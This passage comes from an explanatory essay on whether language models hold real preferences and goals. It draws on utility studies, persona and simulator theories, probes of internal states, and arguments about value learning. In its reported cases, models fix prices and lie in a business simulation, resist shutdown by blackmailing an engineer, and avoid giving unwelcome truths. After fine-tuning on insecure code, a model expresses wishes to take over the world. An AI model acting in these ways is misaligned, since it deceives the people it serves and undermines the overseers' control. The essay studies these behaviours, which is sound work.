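where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Suppose that the fall in poverty has an average utility of 1.0, the kayak 0.4 and a gift of $10 zero, all with a standard deviation of 0.5. These numbers are invented. The model should then choose the fall in poverty over the kayak with probability Φ(0.6/0.71), or about 80%, and the kayak over the $10 about 71% of the time. The same numbers also predict a comparison that nobody has made yet, between the fall in poverty and the $10, at 92%. If the model usually picked the $10 in that comparison, its preferences would go round in a circle, and no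 set of utilities could fit them.

Coin flips would produce a circle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues found that circles became rarer as models got larger, and fell below 1% of sampled sets in the largest. Fitted utilities also predicted the choices of more capable models better. In the conference version of the paper, they correctly predicted 92.0% of GPT-4o's choices on pairs not used for fitting, compared with 50.3% for a program that answered at random. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) repeated the procedure with seven models, including newer ones such as GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, on religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of new choices on average.

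Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its possible results, as decision theory prescribes. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a burning museum, the largest models chose their highest-rated option more than 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that models have value systems in a meaningful sense and don't merely parrot opinions.

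### Valuations that most people would reject

Some of these utilities are disturbing. Mazeika and colleagues asked the models to compare different numbers of lives, and fitted a curve for each group of people:

U(N) = a ln(N) + b,

where N is the number of lives, a measures how much the number matters, and b is the utility of one life. From two such curves they calculated how many lives from one group the model would trade for a life from another. GPT-4o appeared to value one Japanese life as much as about ten American ones, and the life of one atheist as much as those of about ten Christians. It also rated its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Asked outright, the same model may deny that it ranks nationalities at all.

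Even a mild prejudice can produce an exchange rate of ten to one. If the curves for two groups have the same a, the exchange rate between them is exp((b₁ − b₂)/a). If a is 0.1 and one Japanese life has 0.23 more utility than one American life, the rate is e^2.3, or about ten to one. Yet with standard deviations of 0.5, the model would choose one Japanese life over one American life only 63% of the time. The ratio is so large because the number of lives saved barely affects the model's utility. Saving ten Americans rather than one adds only 0.23. That would also be a serious flaw, but a different one from valuing an American life at a tenth of a Japanese life. These numbers are again invented, and GPT-4o's preferences may well be stronger.

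### Wording, order and the missing neutral answer

Critics have asked whether these preferences exist outside the questionnaire, partly because the order of the options can affect the answer. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it picked option A in both orders. Mazeika and colleagues reply that this is how a model expresses indifference when it can't say that it has no preference. When the amount was $10,000, GPT-4o chose the money in both orders, and when it was $1,000, it chose the car in both. Treating "always A" as a tie also made the fitted utilities more accurate for many models.

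This is a good defence for the car, because the preference is clear at the amounts on either side of the tie. But a habit of picking the first option could still sometimes hide a weak preference. Newer models still have the habit. In a 2026 experiment described below, six of 20 models favoured one position so strongly that they would choose the option in that position at least 76% of the time when both options were equally attractive.

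The wording is a more serious problem. Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, changed the labels and rephrased the request, and GPT-4o's utilities stayed much the same. But all these versions asked essentially the same question, which readers criticized as ambiguous. It presents the options as "observations about the state of the world", so a model could be choosing which news it would prefer to hear rather than which event it would bring about. News that doctors have saved ten people from a disease might suggest that many others are ill. When one reader reworded the question, the preferences of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini between nationalities and religions became much weaker. A commenter on *frontier llm race sex exchange rates*, a forum post that applies a similar method to later models, called the criticisms by two forum users, Nostalgebraist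 and Olli, cogent.

Forcing a choice can also create a ranking. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) compared the same countries with and without a neutral answer, in both orders. On a four-point scale with no neutral point, GPT-4o again preferred some countries to others. When it could answer neutrally, it consistently valued lives equally, regardless of nationality. The paper concludes that the way the question is asked largely creates such preferences.

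That conclusion goes a little too far. A neutral answer lets a model avoid revealing a slight preference, and post-training probably rewards it for saying that all lives are equal. A person with a mild prejudice might also choose "equal" if offered it and show the prejudice only when forced to choose, which is why economists use forced choices. But a preference that disappears when a neutral answer is available is poor evidence that the model would sacrifice ten people for one. A more direct test would ask GPT-4o to act as a dispatcher with one ambulance and decide whether to send it to the one or the ten.

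Consistent choices between pairs of options don't guarantee consistency elsewhere. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) examined systems in which a person describes what they like and a model turns the description into numbers. It tested whether one stable utility function, measured in dollars, could reproduce the model's average numerical judgments. As the title indicates, the judgments were not self-consistent. The model was judging on someone else's behalf, so this doesn't refute the earlier results, but it does make it risky to infer precise dollar values from a model's answers.

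### Is the coherence borrowed from people?

Even if a model's preferences are stable, they may come from the people who wrote its training text. Most people prefer $10,000 to $1,000, and a reduction in poverty to a kayak. A model that always gave the most popular human answer would rarely prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and a utility function would fit its choices well. Coherence rules out random answers, but it doesn't distinguish a model with values of its own from one that has learned a typical person's.

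Two of Mazeika and colleagues' results fit this explanation. More capable models had more similar utilities, which the researchers think is probably because their pre-training data overlaps. The researchers also had Llama 3.3 70B answer as various American politicians. The utilities it produced for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, and those for Sanders and Donald Trump at 0.13. A model can therefore produce different preferences when it answers as different people, so the next section discusses whether the assistant's preferences also belong to a character.

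The valuations of lives are harder to explain in this way, because few Americans would say that ten American lives are worth one Japanese life. But Mazeika and colleagues compared models with simulated politicians, not with real people answering the same questions. To tell the explanations apart, researchers would need people's choices, the model's own choices, and the model's forecasts of people's choices, all for the same pairs.

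| Source of the model's preferences | Do its choices match people's? | Do its choices match its forecasts of people? |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate picture of what people prefer | Yes | Yes |
| A distorted picture of what people prefer | No | Yes |
| Something other than a picture of what people prefer | No | No |

The comparison should leave out easy pairs, such as choosing between a gift and an asteroid strike, on which any sensible model and person would agree. It should give models and people the same wording, and measure how well one half of the human sample predicts the other, since no model could be expected to match people better than that. Testing a base model too would show whether a preference existed before post-training.

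The whistleblower study provides the last column of this table for one dilemma, where the models' choices did not match their forecasts. The choices could still plausibly come from human text, because people write about what they ought to do as well as what they do, and a model could base its forecasts on one and its decisions on the other. Researchers should therefore also ask people which choice they consider right.

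### Making models do the work they choose

A model can state a preference without acting on it. Zhou and Ackerman tried to use their models' preferred outcomes as incentives for better work and found no reliable effect, according to the summary in *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026). A person who badly wanted a certain policy would probably work harder to get it.

Wang and colleagues tried to measure preferences with more at stake, by making models do the tasks they chose. They tested 20 models from ten developers, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, in three experiments:

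- In the first, a model chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, for example 40 or 80 items, and then did it. Three tasks were tedious: converting temperatures, sorting words alphabetically and writing Roman numerals. The other three were creative, such as inventing metaphors.
- In the second, it chose which of two questions to answer. Most of the questions came from Quora, a website where people ask the public for answers.
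- In the third, it chose between two work assignments from different industries and started on one. The researchers stopped it after 300 tokens to save money, but the model did not know that they would.

Models chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious than when it was creative, even when the two tasks required the same amount of text. The researchers call this tedium aversion, and it was stronger in more capable models. Among the work assignments, models preferred professional, scientific and technical services most and real estate least.

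Most surprisingly, Wang and colleagues found that nearly every model preferred the type of question they call leisure to the nine other types. To create these questions, they first told the models that they had free time and could write about anything. Another model labelled 336 of the 400 resulting essays as contemplative, and memory and attention were the most common themes. The researchers then had a model work backwards from such writing to create 20 questions that would elicit it. They compared these with 180 real Quora questions, including requests for advice, explanations and technical help. The gap between the most and least popular types was usually more than 600 points on the Elo scale used in chess. With a gap of 600 points, the favourite would win 97% of direct comparisons.

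Models also avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. With other features held constant, such a question scored 310 Elo points lower, so it would be chosen over an otherwise equal question about 14% of the time. Wang and colleagues call this covert sycophancy, because by not answering, the model avoids disappointing the user.

Wang and colleagues argue that the aims of training do not explain many of these preferences. They call these preferences emergent, meaning that nobody seems to have deliberately trained models to have them. Developers earn money from models that do tedious work, so they have no reason to teach models to avoid it. Post-training rewards models for answering users' questions and, in many cases, for programming, not for reflecting on silence or memory. A model trained to be helpful and honest should not avoid hard truths.

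This is a reasonable case against deliberate training, but training can also produce a preference unintentionally. Pre-training text is full of people complaining about dull work and enjoying abstract conversation, so a model may dislike alphabetising simply because people do. Rewards can also have side effects. All three tedious tasks had answers that can be checked and the creative ones did not, so a model penalised for mistakes during training might learn to prefer shorter lists of conversions even if boredom played no part.

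The leisure result has a similar weakness. The leisure questions were the only ones in that comparison written by a model, and Wang and colleagues also found that models prefer well-written questions, so part of the preference may be for style rather than subject. Testing human-written questions on the same reflective themes would help separate the two.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they tested no base models and no people. Without data from people, we can't tell whether the models choose as people would. Most people would presumably also rather write ten metaphors than convert 80 temperatures, and many would avoid telling a stranger something unpleasant. It is also unclear whether doing the task is a burden to a model, as it would be to a person who had to give up an afternoon.

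The choices were fairly consistent. More capable models had lower rates of circular preferences on the Quora questions (a correlation of −0.67). On the work assignments, the evidence for this trend was weak once the researchers excluded models that strongly tended to pick the option in one position. Wang and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Yamin and colleagues that found only moderate coherence in models' revealed preferences, so the near-perfect fits from questionnaires may not carry over to other choices.

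### Favouring whoever the model is told it is

People tend to think well of themselves and of anything connected with them. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) looked for the same bias in eight models, using 72 experiments and about 41,000 queries. In the basic test, a model received a list of pleasant and unpleasant words and had to write one of two names, such as GPT or Gemini, next to each word. An unbiased model would favour each name half the time.

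On OpenAI's website, GPT-4o paired nearly all the pleasant words with its own name and the unpleasant ones with its rival's. The bias disappeared when Lehr and colleagues used the interface for programmers, where the model had no hidden instruction identifying it as ChatGPT. Without such an instruction, some models gave the wrong name when asked who they were. The researchers could therefore assign GPT-4o an identity, true or false. The table gives the share of words that it placed in GPT's favour.

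| What GPT-4o had been told | GPT against Gemini | GPT against Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Website, with its usual instructions | 98% | 90% |
| Programmers' interface, no identity | 53% | 51% |
| "You are ChatGPT" (paraphrased) | 94% | 91% |
| That it was the rival model | 0.2% | 0.4% |

One line of instruction reversed the preference completely. Gemini 2.0 Flash changed in the same direction, though less consistently. When told it was GPT, it favoured Gemini over GPT in 56% of placements, down from 99%. The bias also extended to an invented model, Kingo, and its invented developer, neither of which could have appeared in the models' training data.

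Telling a model that it was not ChatGPT did not make it favour ChatGPT, so mentioning a name was not enough to produce the bias. Instructions to be neutral hardly reduced the bias, which Lehr and colleagues take as evidence against role-play. That inference is weak, because a model told to be neutral could still be playing a character that favours itself. Their pronoun test is more informative. Models given no identity still paired words such as "me" and "myself" with pleasant words and "them" with unpleasant ones. This result would be expected if models had learned from people's writing that speakers usually present themselves favourably, but the experiment can't confirm where the association came from.

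The bias also affected advice. In one test, an executive asked for an evaluation of a job candidate who had praised one model and dismissed another. When GPT-4o was told it was ChatGPT, it rated the candidate who praised GPT at 5.17 on a seven-point scale and the one who praised Gemini at 4.98. When it was told it was Gemini, the scores were 5.05 and 5.12. The 24 comparisons of this kind also covered security software and a medical chatbot, and in 20 of them the models significantly favoured the option that matched their assigned identity. The differences were usually less than a quarter of a point, so they would matter mainly when candidates were close. The experiments used models from 2025 and earlier. They can show that the bias resembles a human one, but not that it is equally strong, because Lehr and colleagues did not put human evaluators in the same position.

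### The values that appear in real conversations

All these experiments put models in situations that users seldom create. In *Values in the Wild* (2025), Huang, Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic studied ordinary use instead. They took about 700,000 anonymised conversations with Claude from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which the reply called for judgment, not just facts. They used Claude to identify the values its replies expressed, such as an emphasis on safety in advice about a baby's care.

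"Values in the Wild" reports 3,307 distinct values in Claude's conversations with users. The most common included helpfulness, professionalism and transparency, which are more the values of a good adviser at work than of a typical person choosing how to live. Other values depended on the subject. Claude tended to emphasise healthy boundaries when users asked about relationships, and historical accuracy when they asked about controversial events. A fixed questionnaire would miss much of this variation.

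Claude strongly supported the user's values in 28.2% of the conversations. It reframed them in 6.6%, for example by acknowledging them and adding another perspective. It strongly resisted them in 3.0%, usually when the user wanted something unethical or harmful. The cases of resistance may reveal the most about Claude's own values, because agreement could come from shared values or from a habit of going along with the user.

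Unlike the forced choices, the study's conversations are real, but Claude rarely had to give up one thing for another in them. A reply that praises honesty doesn't show that Claude would choose honesty if that meant giving up something else. Claude also classified the values, so it may have missed some that it takes for granted. The study didn't compare Claude with human advisers, who might also agree with most of the same users and object to a few.

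## Do the preferences belong to the model or to a character it plays?

Whether GPT-4o favoured GPT or its rival depended on which one researchers had told it it was, so at least one of its preferences depended on the character it was playing. The same question applies to more serious behaviour. In a simulation that Marks and colleagues mention, Claude Opus 4.6 had to run a business as profitably as possible, and it fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations to cut its costs. Claude may have been continuing a story about a ruthless manager, as it would have continued one about an honest manager. Ruthlessness under such orders may instead be a trait of the assistant persona that Anthropic trained. The model might also have aims of its own beneath the persona, or have picked up greed from the people whose text it learned to imitate. A developer who wanted to prevent price-fixing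 would need to know which explanation is right, because rewriting the instructions would do little about an aim that every character shares.

### A simulator with no aims of its own

In the 2022 essay *Simulators*, the pseudonymous writer janus compares a base model to the laws of physics. Those laws determine how a rock falls and how a politician's brain works, but they have no aims. Similarly, a base model determines how a text continues, but any aims in the text belong to the characters.

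Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role play with large language models*, give a similar account of chatbots and illustrate it with the game of twenty questions. A human player thinks of an object and then answers questions about it. A chatbot may claim to have thought of an object without having settled on one. If the user asks for the answer and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits the earlier answers. The same could happen with aims. A chatbot's hints about a secret plan may fit several plans, and the model may not have picked one until it writes it down.

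The best argument for this view comes from pre-training, which rewards only accurate prediction. A model that steered stories towards an outcome it preferred would predict them less well, and training would correct it. If the view is right, a model's preferences should change with the speaker, and its characters should share no aims beyond those common among human writers. GPT-4o's reversal fits this prediction, as do the very different utilities that Llama 3.3 70B produced for Bernie Sanders and Donald Trump. But most people use assistants, not base models. Developers train an assistant to play the same character across conversations, which could give it aims that a base model lacks.

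### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues share this view of base models and extend it to assistants. They argue that a model learns during pre-training to write as real people, fictional characters, and real and fictional AI systems, and that post-training then refines one persona, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine what the system does. They question whether values should be attributed to the model itself, but think attributing them to the Assistant is as sensible as attributing ambition to David, who wrote Linda's lukewarm reference.

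Their theory makes a prediction about training. When developers reward a reply, the Assistant should become more like the kind of character who would give it. In the strictest version of this idea, training works like Bayesian updating:

P(persona | reply) ∝ P(persona) × P(reply | persona).

After training on a reply, the new probability of a persona is proportional to its old probability times the chance that such a persona would give that reply. Suppose a model starts with a 99% probability that the Assistant is honest and a 1% probability that it is malicious. Suppose also that when a user asks for ordinary code, an honest programmer leaves a security hole 1% of the time and a malicious one 50% of the time. One training example with a security hole then raises the probability of malice from 1% to 34%, and a second raises it to 96%.

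These numbers are invented, but Betley and colleagues found an effect of this kind in 2025. After they trained a model to write insecure code, it expressed wishes to harm people and take over the world, which have no obvious connection to programming. Other researchers found that this broad change does not occur if the user in the training examples asks for insecure code. An honest programmer would comply with that request almost as often as a malicious one, so complying is weak evidence of character. These two results are good evidence for the theory, because a model that had only learned a habit of writing bad code should have behaved the same way in both experiments.

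Other evidence comes from what assistants write about themselves. Asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 referred to "our ancestors" and "our bodies". When researchers began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with half a sentence about hiding a secret goal, the model completed it by giving the goal as making paperclips, a standard aim of runaway AIs in stories and thought experiments. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training rewarded that aim, so they think the model took it from texts about AI.

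Studies of models' internal activity also provide evidence. In GPT-4o, Miles Wang and colleagues (2025) found a pattern of activity that strongly controls the broad misbehaviour caused by training on bad examples. The same pattern appears when the model reads quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text. Lu and colleagues found a direction in models' internal states that separates the Assistant from other characters. This direction already exists before post-training, when it seems to represent helpful human professionals.

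The theory can explain away some failures, which makes part of the evidence hard to weigh. Language models that are good at advanced mathematics have wrongly ranked 9.11 above 9.9. Marks and colleagues attribute such errors to the underlying model's limited ability to portray the Assistant, just as an author who doesn't know a subject might write a false line for an expert character. They may be right, but if the theory attributes human-like behaviour to the persona and strange behaviour to the underlying model, more examples of either will not test it. The training experiments are more informative because their results could have contradicted the theory.

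### What the persona may leave out

Marks and colleagues ask whether all of an assistant's agency comes from the persona, and they do not claim that the persona explains everything. They define agency roughly as having preferences about future states, reasoning about the consequences of actions, and acting to bring about the preferred states. On one extreme view, the model is like an operating system that runs the character and has no preferences of its own. On the opposite view, the model is a "shoggoth", an alien creature from horror fiction, that wears the Assistant as a mask and could take it off in unusual circumstances.

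Some possibilities lie in between. A company might train a model to keep users engaged, and the model might learn to try one character after another until the user stays. The system would then pursue engagement even if none of its characters cared about it. Deception could arise in the same way. Suppose a model can write as Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, or as Bob, who knows nothing after 2020. Its developers train it to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to write as an Alice who lies, or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up, which would mislead the user even though neither character lies.

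Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect advanced AI to develop strange aims, argue that a model is different from the characters it plays. In *Won’t LLMs be like the humans in the data they’re trained on?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they point out that predicting many individuals takes different machinery from being one of them. This argument shows that the model need not share its characters' aims, but it doesn't show that the model has other aims of its own.

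Reward-based training is a more plausible source of such aims. Programs have learned superhuman chess and Go from rewards, without human examples, so their goal-directed behaviour cannot have come from imitating people. If assistants acquire aims this way, the aims should persist when the character changes and become more noticeable as developers use more reward-based training. Marks and colleagues reply that a model can earn its rewards more easily by using its existing ability to write in the voice of a helpful person. Training would probably adapt that ability before it built a new agent, much as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones into arms, wings and flippers.

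They also report an experiment whose result a pure simulator would not produce. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user promises to flip a coin. On heads, the Assistant must solve a probability problem about dice, and on tails, it must write a program for poisoning a city's water. The message breaks off just before the result, and the model had to continue it in the user's words. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 versions of the message, it gave substantially higher probabilities to the result that led to the task the Assistant prefers. The base model typically gave each result about 50%.

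This supports the simulator account of base models, but it shows that post-training can affect more than what the Assistant says. The model may have preferences that match the Assistant's, the Assistant's traits may carry over into other text, or the model may have learned to write stories that turn out as the Assistant would want. A more mundane possibility is that post-training taught the model to avoid text about poisoning, whoever is speaking. Repeating the experiment with two harmless tasks, one interesting and one tedious, would help rule that out.

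Outside the chat format, assistants mostly behave like base models. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the usual user and assistant markers, it treated the request as part of a data file and wrote more of the file. A model with strong aims of its own would presumably do something more purposeful when it wasn't prompted to play the Assistant. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their theory is. They saw no sign that it predicted behaviour less well during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they think much more post-training could make it less accurate.

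### One preference direction for opposite characters

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, looked for preferences inside two open models, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B. They had each model choose between pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000, which included maths problems, stories and harmful requests. From these choices they calculated a utility for each task, as Mazeika and colleagues had done. They also recorded the model's internal state at the end of each task's prompt, which is a long list of numbers, x. They then found the weights w and constant b that best predicted the utilities:

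predicted utility = w · x + b.

Such a formula is called a linear probe. Its weights define a direction in the space of possible internal states, and the further a state lies in that direction, the more the model should prefer the task. To test whether the direction affects the model's choices, the researchers shifted its internal state in that direction for one task and in the opposite direction for the other.

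| Test | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen 3.5 122B |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between predicted and measured utilities, new tasks | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Same correlation, on topics left out when fitting the probe | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Chance of choosing a task, from the strongest shift against it to the strongest shift towards it | 1% to 99% | No comparable effect |

A probe could score well just by recognising popular topics. To test for this, Gilg and colleagues gave the models a ten-sentence biography to adopt and changed only one sentence, for example from finding talks about AI painfully dull to being fascinated by them. Of 50 tasks, the one matching the changed sentence ranked first in 36 of 40 comparisons for Gemma and 26 of 28 for Qwen. The probe therefore responds to the model's current preferences, not only to the subject of the task.

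They also had Gemma play six characters, including a mathematician, a slacker and Damien Kross, a villain who enjoys other people's suffering. Kross's utilities correlated at −0.15 with the Assistant's. The probe's predictions correlated with his utilities at +0.24, whereas a probe that had learned only the Assistant's preferences should have had a correlation near −0.15. The prediction is still weak, explaining only about 6% of the variance (0.24²). Shifting the internal state along the direction found with the Assistant alone had a much stronger effect. Averaged over the six characters, it moved the chance of choosing a task from about 5% to 95%. It could even make Kross choose helpful tasks, so the direction does not simply make the model follow its character description more closely.

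These results suggest that Gemma uses some of the same machinery to represent how good an option is for whichever character it is playing, which fits both the simulator account and the persona selection model. Gilg and colleagues also looked for signs that every character retains some of the Assistant's preferences. The probes' errors leaned towards the preferences of the character used to fit them, and no more towards the Assistant's than towards those of several other characters. This is evidence against an Assistant hidden beneath all the characters, but weaker evidence against a shoggoth, because the comparison covered only seven known sets of preferences. An alien agent's aims need not resemble any of these, or affect choices such as whether to do a maths problem or write a story.

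We also don't know whether the direction represents something the model wants or something it knows about a character. A novelist planning a villain's next move must keep track of what the villain wants. If a surgeon could alter that information in her brain, she would write different choices for him without wanting anything different herself. Shifting Gemma's internal state may likewise change a character's choices without changing anything the model itself wants.

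Characters also don't always share a direction. Gilg and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen into a sadist and found that the Assistant's probe had a correlation of 0.94 with the Assistant's utilities but −0.10 with the sadist's. The sadist's probe had a correlation of 0.71 with the sadist's utilities but only +0.05 with the Assistant's. Perhaps fine-tuning creates new preferences, while a prompt only reuses existing ones. But in Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, the Assistant's probe did transfer to some extent to characters that other researchers had trained into the model. Gilg and colleagues therefore suggest that small models may use shared machinery for their characters' preferences, while larger models keep them separate. If so, the results for Gemma may not apply to the largest assistants.

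### Does imitation bring goals with it?

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, is more concerned about what models learn from the people they imitate. In *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, Russell (2023) notes that people choose their words for a purpose, such as winning an election or getting someone to marry them. A model that learns to imitate those choices will probably learn the purposes too, as separate "modes" of writing, just as it learns separate languages from mixed text. When something in a conversation activates a mode, the model will tend to choose words that serve that mode's goal.

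Russell's example is Sydney, an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which wrote page after page telling the journalist Kevin Roose that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. A model's goals need not be consistent. It might persuade one user that global warming is a serious threat and another that it is a hoax. This much is compatible with the simulator account, in which aims also change with the text. Russell differs mainly in treating these aims as the system's own.

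He has repeated this view since. In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), submitted to a US Senate forum that December, he wrote that one would expect imitation to give models human-like objectives, but that we cannot determine what these are or when they might become active. In later remarks in the Hindustan Times' *AI that learns from humans is picking up our survival instinct*, he said imitation will likely make AI systems want what people want, including wealth, power and staying alive.

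Goals that are harmless in a person can be dangerous in a machine. In his talk *How Not To Destroy the World With AI* (2023), Russell distinguishes goals that anyone can achieve on everyone's behalf, such as mitigating climate change, from goals that refer to the person who has them. When he wants coffee, he wants to drink it himself. A helpful robot would bring him a cup, but a robot that had copied his goal would try to drink the coffee itself. It would be far worse for a machine to copy a person's goal of ruling the world.

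As evidence, he cites tests in which AI systems blackmailed an engineer they expected to switch them off. But in a note quoted in Talking Points Memo's *An Important Note on Silicon Valley AI Models (LLMs)*, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio points out that a system could resist being switched off without having copied a fear of death, because staying in operation is useful for almost any goal. He thinks imitation may reinforce the tendency, since self-preservation is a pervasive theme in human writing.

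Whether imitation brings goals with it also depends on why the imitator imitates. A teenager who copies his older brother's swagger does it because he already wanted people to admire him. He chooses what to copy with that in mind, and stops if people laugh. A base model has no such prior wish. It imitates because training adjusted its parameters until its output resembled human text, so we don't need to suppose a hidden agent with its own reasons for imitating. But the teenager's other concerns also limit how far he takes the act. A model that copies how people pursue money has no separate concerns to hold it back, so if it plays a greedy trader with access to a real bank account, it may actually pursue money.

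The contrast is less sharp in practice. People also follow familiar scripts without wanting the result, as when someone sets off for work on a day off. An assistant's training also includes rewards, which strengthen whatever behaviour earns them, much as admiration strengthens the swagger. This could stabilise an aim that starts as one mode among many, but the aim could also drift away from anything human. A reader's comment on the forum post *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* describes the optimistic view that systems that start from imitation might keep human-like goals even as reward-based training makes them far more capable.

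Even if imitation does instil goals, they may not be dangerous. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) reject six arguments that a sufficiently advanced imitator of people would threaten humanity with extinction. One reason for optimism is that no human has gained control over all of humanity, and very few would let it die out if they did, so a system that did both would be a very poor imitation of a person. This is a good reply for systems that only imitate, but assistants also learn from rewards, so their behaviour can move away from what people do.

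Some direct evidence also suggests that imitation doesn't reproduce how people set goals. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans’ in an Open-Ended Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared people with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Centaur in a learning task where participants chose their own goals. All four models' choices differed substantially from people's. Centaur's result is the most surprising, because its developers had trained it on millions of choices from psychology experiments. However, deciding what to practise in an experiment is different from wanting money or survival, so these results are only weak evidence against Russell's claim.

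### When does a disposition amount to a goal?

Part of the disagreement is about what it means to have a goal. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), the philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that something has beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict its behaviour in detail by treating it as having them. By this standard, a model whose choices fit a utility function in new cases has preferences, whatever happens inside it. This standard is useful because it focuses on what a system will do. For example, a program that finds a new way to get money whenever someone blocks the old one needs watching, whether or not it really wants money.

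Critics object that this makes goals too easy to have. A thermostat reliably keeps a room at 20 degrees, but few people would say it wants warmth. In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that looks up a sensible reply to everything in an enormous table of possible conversations. It would seem intelligent without thinking, and a similar table could produce stable preferences without weighing anything. Philosophers who find this convincing also require the right kind of internal cause. Gilg and colleagues set out three such conditions: something inside the model should predict its choices, change when its preferences change, and affect its choices when researchers manipulate that internal feature. The direction in Gemma meets all three, but they could not show the third for Qwen.

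Marks and colleagues use a definition of agency that also requires reasoning about consequences, which excludes the thermostat. A stricter standard would count only beings for whom things can go well or badly. Gilg and colleagues suggest that this requires broadly consistent preferences, which makes personas better candidates than models. Their experiments did not test whether things can go well or badly for personas or models.

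None of these standards settles whether the goal belongs to the model or the persona. If GPT-4o's preference for GPT belongs to the model, it is hardly stable, because a one-line instruction reverses it. If it belongs to the persona, it may be quite stable, but only while the model writes as that persona. A person's priorities also change between the office and home, but the person has the same body and memories in both places.

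A sceptic can also point to fiction. David's ambition to get the vice-president's job explains his choices in the story about Linda, but no real person has that ambition. The ambition is harmless while it stays in the story. If an assistant with access to an email account played David, it could send the reference, and a real Linda would lose the job even if only a character had wanted it.

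## Does knowing what people value make an AI want it?

A model can use the same knowledge of people to write as a kind character or a cruel one. If understanding human values tends to make a system act on them, more capable models should also be safer; otherwise, they may only become better at pursuing other goals. Researchers debated this long before chatbots could give moral advice.

### The burning building

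In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagines a device called the Outcome Pump, which resets time until a specified outcome occurs. Your elderly mother is trapped in a burning building and you can't reach her. The device doesn't understand language, so you have it match a photo of her and favour outcomes in which she is further from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If you add a rule against explosions, she falls out of a second-storey window and breaks her neck.

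A human rescuer doesn't need to be told not to blow up the building, because it would never occur to him. A safe wish would have to include everything that makes some rescues better than others, such as your mother's health, her state of mind, and the lives of other people and the family dog. Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality". In technical terms, human values have high algorithmic complexity, meaning even the shortest program that reproduced all our judgments would be long.

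Many readers later took the essay as a prediction that AI would fail to understand such things, and chatbots then seemed to prove it wrong. In a note added in May 2024, Yudkowsky calls this reading a misrepresentation. He points out that the Outcome Pump isn't an AI, and says the essay is about how much a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) would have to want, not about what it could predict or understand.

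Rob Bensinger, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made the distinction explicit in 2013 in answer to critics who thought that an AI too confused to tell human happiness from a permanent drug drip would be too confused to be dangerous. Bensinger agreed that a superintelligence would know what its makers had meant. But he argued that the makers write its goals at the start, when neither they nor the program fully understand human values. If those goals are slightly wrong, the system will later understand the mistake but have no reason to correct it. The makers also can't ask the superintelligence how to write its goals, because it doesn't exist yet when they write them.

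Soares argues in *The Value Learning Problem* that such a machine will act as programmed, which may not be what its makers intended. MIRI's researchers compared this to contraception. People who learn that evolution "intended" sex for reproduction still want what they wanted before, and they don't start to disapprove of contraceptives.

### What GPT-3 changed

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described how developers might never have a good time to give an AI human values. An early AI might be unable to represent any value that matters to people. A superintelligent AI could represent such values, but might resist any attempt to change its goals.

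After OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, two forum users argued about whether language models could solve the problem of aligning AI with human values. One expected a later GPT model to represent those values well without resisting changes to its goals, since a text predictor has no goals to defend. The other replied that the difficulty had always been making an arbitrarily intelligent agent act in ways that preserve our values, rather than building a system that models them, and that this was a problem for reinforcement learning (training by reward) rather than prediction. The first user answered that a solution to the prediction problem could supply the reward. If a model can tell good outcomes from bad, developers can have it score another system's behaviour and train that system on the scores.

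Much of the later debate is about whether that step works. But AI became good at language earlier than MIRI staff expected, as they have acknowledged. This created a period in which a system understands a good deal about human values while developers can still retrain it.

### Barnett's argument about GPT-4

In 2023, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett turned this into a more careful argument. He granted that MIRI had never expected a superintelligence to misunderstand people, but he disputed the claim that value identification is hard. To solve that problem, developers need a function they can consult, because a system that merely understood human values might lie about them or say nothing.

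1. To build a safe and powerful optimiser, developers need a function that tells good outcomes from bad, and they need to make the system pursue what the function approves.
2. MIRI's writers presented both tasks as hard, and they thought the first was hard because human values are complex.
3. A function is good enough for the first task if it judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person.
4. GPT-4 comes close to that standard when someone describes an outcome and asks about it in plain words, and later models will come closer.
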